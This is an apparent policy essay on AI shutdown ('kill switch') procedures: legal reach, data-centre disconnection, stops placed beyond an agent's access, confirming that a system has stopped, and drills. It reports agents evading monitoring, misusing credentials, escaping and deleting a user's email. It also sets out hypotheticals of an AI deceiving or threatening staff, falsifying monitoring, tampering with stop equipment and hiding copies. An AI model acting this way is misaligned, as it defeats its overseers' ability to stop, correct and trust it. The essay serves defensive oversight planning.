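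Cutting power to many data centres at once could also harm the grid, which has to keep supply and demand in balance. In *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, Owens (2026) uses the sudden loss of more than 3 gigawatts of data-centre demand in Virginia to argue for rules on how these sites operate, as well as on what they cost. An order that removed a similar load would need to involve the grid operator from the start.

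Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. This is mostly fair, although the AI Kill Switch Act would take a step towards implementation by making large AI companies maintain working controls. Those controls would be of little use in the scenario. The developer would probably be covered but unable to stop the agent. The mid-sized firm might earn less than the bill's $500 million threshold. The data-centre operator could disconnect the machines within minutes, but it only rents out space and power, so the bill probably wouldn't cover it either.

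The most useful reform would therefore be at the fourth step. A data-centre lease could require the operator to disconnect a customer's machines on receiving a valid order, and to keep a current record of which machines belong to each customer. The operator would then have a contractual right to act and less fear of a lawsuit, and officials might not have to wait for a court order to compel the operator. Forged orders would become more dangerous, so the operator would also need a reliable way to confirm an order with the government before disconnecting a customer such as a hospital's supplier.

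### When the system acts against its own shutdown

The greatest difference between an AI system and a warhead is that the AI system may act to prevent its own shutdown. Colgan and colleagues report that, in tests, AI agents have shown signs of being able to evade monitoring, and have obtained and used credentials that their operators didn't know about. This behavior could make the agents as hard to stop as if they wanted to survive, though it doesn't prove that they do.

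Colgan and colleagues describe four ways the earlier steps could all fail, leaving only the power supply to cut. The developer may be unwilling or unable to act, the system may have turned the company's credentials and monitoring against it, or people may not agree in time that they have lost control. If these failures were independent and each had a 10% chance of happening in an emergency, all four would coincide once in 10,000 emergencies. But a capable system could cause all four, and would try to, by deceiving or threatening the people in charge, tampering with the computers that would carry out the order, and falsifying the monitoring.

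An AI agent may have a valid account on the operator's network, so at least one way of stopping it should be on equipment to which it has neither credentials nor a network connection. A person should be able to operate that stop by hand, for example by unplugging a network cable, which works however capable the agent is. Stops that depend on the model following the order, or on the software that connects it to its tools, are also worth having because they are fast and affect little else.

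OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial version of this separation. After its agents escaped, the company began adding barriers designed so that breaking into one task or service would not by itself give an agent access to the internet or other internal networks. Such barriers give people time to stop an agent before it reaches the controls for the stop.

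Stops outside the agent's reach usually interrupt other work too, so the operator should try a narrower stop first if the agent has only made a mistake. If the agent has already interfered with one stop, trying another of the same kind mainly gives it more time, so the operator should go straight to a stop outside its reach.

Protecting the equipment isn't enough if the agent can influence the people who use it. An agent with access to the company's email could tell the engineers that the alarm was a drill or that the director had cancelled the stop. An order to cancel a stop therefore needs at least as much authentication as the stop itself. The engineers also need evidence from records the agent can't alter, or they may never see a reason to act.

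Using AI models as defenders complicates this separation. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Models may be the only defenders fast enough, and Axios reports that the company's goal is a fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. But if people can stop a model only with another model's help, they also have to trust the second model. The outer stop should still work when every AI system in the company is off or under suspicion.

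### Knowing that the system has stopped

Willison's script is a good example of independent confirmation because it tested the service from outside and didn't rely on Anthropic's announcement. But it showed only that one customer could no longer use Fable 5, not whether the other model named in the order was also off or whether anyone inside the company was still running either model. A few such tests from different countries would be nearly enough to confirm that a product had been withdrawn from the public. They would prove very little about whether a dangerous agent had stopped, since an agent can keep working while refusing every outside request.

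Confirming that an agent has stopped requires evidence from several sources. The data-centre operator can check whether the machines are drawing power, and the network company can check whether they are still sending traffic. The services the agent had broken into can check whether anyone is still using its credentials. These records are most useful when they come from companies the agent hasn't broken into. In the Brown scenario, the firm's own logs were false from the beginning, and they would presumably have recorded a successful shutdown even if the agent were still running. If a system might be deceptive, its own data is by far the weakest kind of evidence that the AI Kill Switch Act would accept.

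Copies are a harder problem, because investigators can confirm that a particular machine is off but can't directly observe that no other copy exists. Suppose an agent has made 20 copies and a search has a 90% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all 20 is only about 12%. If the chance for each copy is 99%, it rises to 82%, which still leaves a nearly one in five chance that at least one copy is running.

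Investigators will then have to judge whether a copy survives from the absence of any sign of one, which is much weaker evidence if the copy is hiding. Suppose they start with a 50% chance that a copy has survived, and a surviving copy would have a 20% chance of revealing itself on any given day. After two weeks without a sign, the chance that a copy survives falls to about 4%. But if the copy is deliberately hiding and has only a 1% chance of revealing itself each day, the same two weeks lower the probability only to about 46%.

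Confirmation should continue after the shutdown. The authority could announce which machines and accounts it has verified as stopped, and keep looking for the rest without declaring the incident over. Companies that were attacked should keep blocking the old credentials for months.

Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, and note that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. If an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power to its last known location is unlikely to help. This is the strongest reason to spend money on early detection and containment, even if that leaves less for improving off switches.

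### What drills should measure

Nuclear forces use exercises to test their procedures. Looking Glass crews practised launch procedures in the air. In the late 1970s, President Carter had his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, hold unannounced evacuation drills at the White House. Hays writes that the drills clearly showed weaknesses in the plans for moving the country's leaders to safety. A scheduled exercise might have missed these weaknesses because everyone would have been in the right place.

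An AI stop needs the same kind of test, because six steps have to succeed in sequence. Someone has to notice the problem and decide to act. The order has to arrive, the recipient has to accept it as genuine, the staff have to carry it out, and the system has to stay stopped. If each step works 95% of the time, all six succeed only about 74% of the time. Adding a second, independent route for the order raises that to just 77%, because the other five steps are no more reliable. A company should therefore time and score each step separately, or it may spend its money improving the wrong one.

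Detection may well be the weakest step. Axios reports that Anthropic tested the monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, by running it ten times on 40 simulated attacks designed to be difficult. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time, caught eight every time, and caught the other twelve only in some runs. If detection works half the time and each of the other five steps still works 95% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds about 39% of the time. Detection could be much better for ordinary misbehaviour, which may be easier to catch. One successful drill still proves little, because monitoring that catches an attack once may miss it the next time.

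METR tested Anthropic's system differently, by spending three weeks attacking it. It found several unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. OpenAI examined its past failure and estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI built this monitoring after studying the incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence that it would catch a new attack.

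These mainly test detection. OpenAI's new procedure also sets time limits that a drill of the whole response could check. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the alert has the highest priority, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, which is the opposite of what the responders did on June 27. Even if everyone meets these targets, a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after the monitoring system first detects it.

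An hour is much better than the week or so that OpenAI took to connect the break-in to its agents, but it may still be too long for an agent that works quickly. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) describes a Meta AI safety director watching her own agent delete her email. Even a person who sees the damage happening needs a stop that works faster than the agent does.

A company that reports only its average response time could hide serious failures. If nine drills take 10 minutes each and the tenth takes six hours because nobody answers the phone, the average is 45 minutes, but an agent that does its damage in an hour would still succeed one time in ten. The slowest response and the share of drills that met the target are more useful figures. Drills should also record how many other services the stop took down and how long a safe restart took, because an operator that fears a chaotic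 restart will hesitate to stop a system.

OpenAI carried out a large internal stop after the July incident. It paused its most advanced models in research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each workload before letting it resume. It acknowledged great cost and delay. Because the whole company already knew there was an emergency, the pause revealed less about the first hour of a stop than a surprise test at three in the morning would.

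Exercises can be dangerous too. In 1979 a training tape at NORAD, the North American air defence command, produced a false warning of a Soviet attack, and nuclear forces went on heightened alert. Four years later, according to Hays, the Soviet Union nearly mistook the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 for the prelude to a nuclear attack. Another company could similarly mistake a simulated AI escape for a real one and shut down a service its customers needed. Staff who are used to drills might also assume a real alarm is another drill.

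AI companies can reduce both risks in a simple way that nuclear forces can't. Most AI stops can be undone, so a company can hold a surprise drill on a system that nobody urgently needs and let the staff complete the stop. The staff don't have to know whether the alarm is real, because the right response is the same. Drills on software for a hospital or power grid would need more care, such as switching to the backup first and telling the people who depend on the service.

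The Brown scenario calls for a different exercise, with the developer, the firm using the model, the data-centre operator, the utility and government lawyers in one room. They would have to find out, without needing to switch anything off, who could identify the machines, which contract or law allowed someone to disconnect them, and how long a judge would take. Several of the obstacles Colgan and colleagues describe would probably appear within the first hour, when they would still be easy to fix.

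The results would be more useful if companies shared them. Hayes and colleagues found no common standards of performance among the world's nuclear command systems, and much reluctance to admit past failures. They suggest that commanders would benefit from a "worst practice guide" that records errors and accidents. AI companies have less reason for secrecy, since disclosing a failed drill wouldn't invite a nuclear attack, but they still have reason to fear bad publicity and fines. A regulator could collect reports of failures, publish what went wrong without naming the companies, and penalize companies only for hiding failures.
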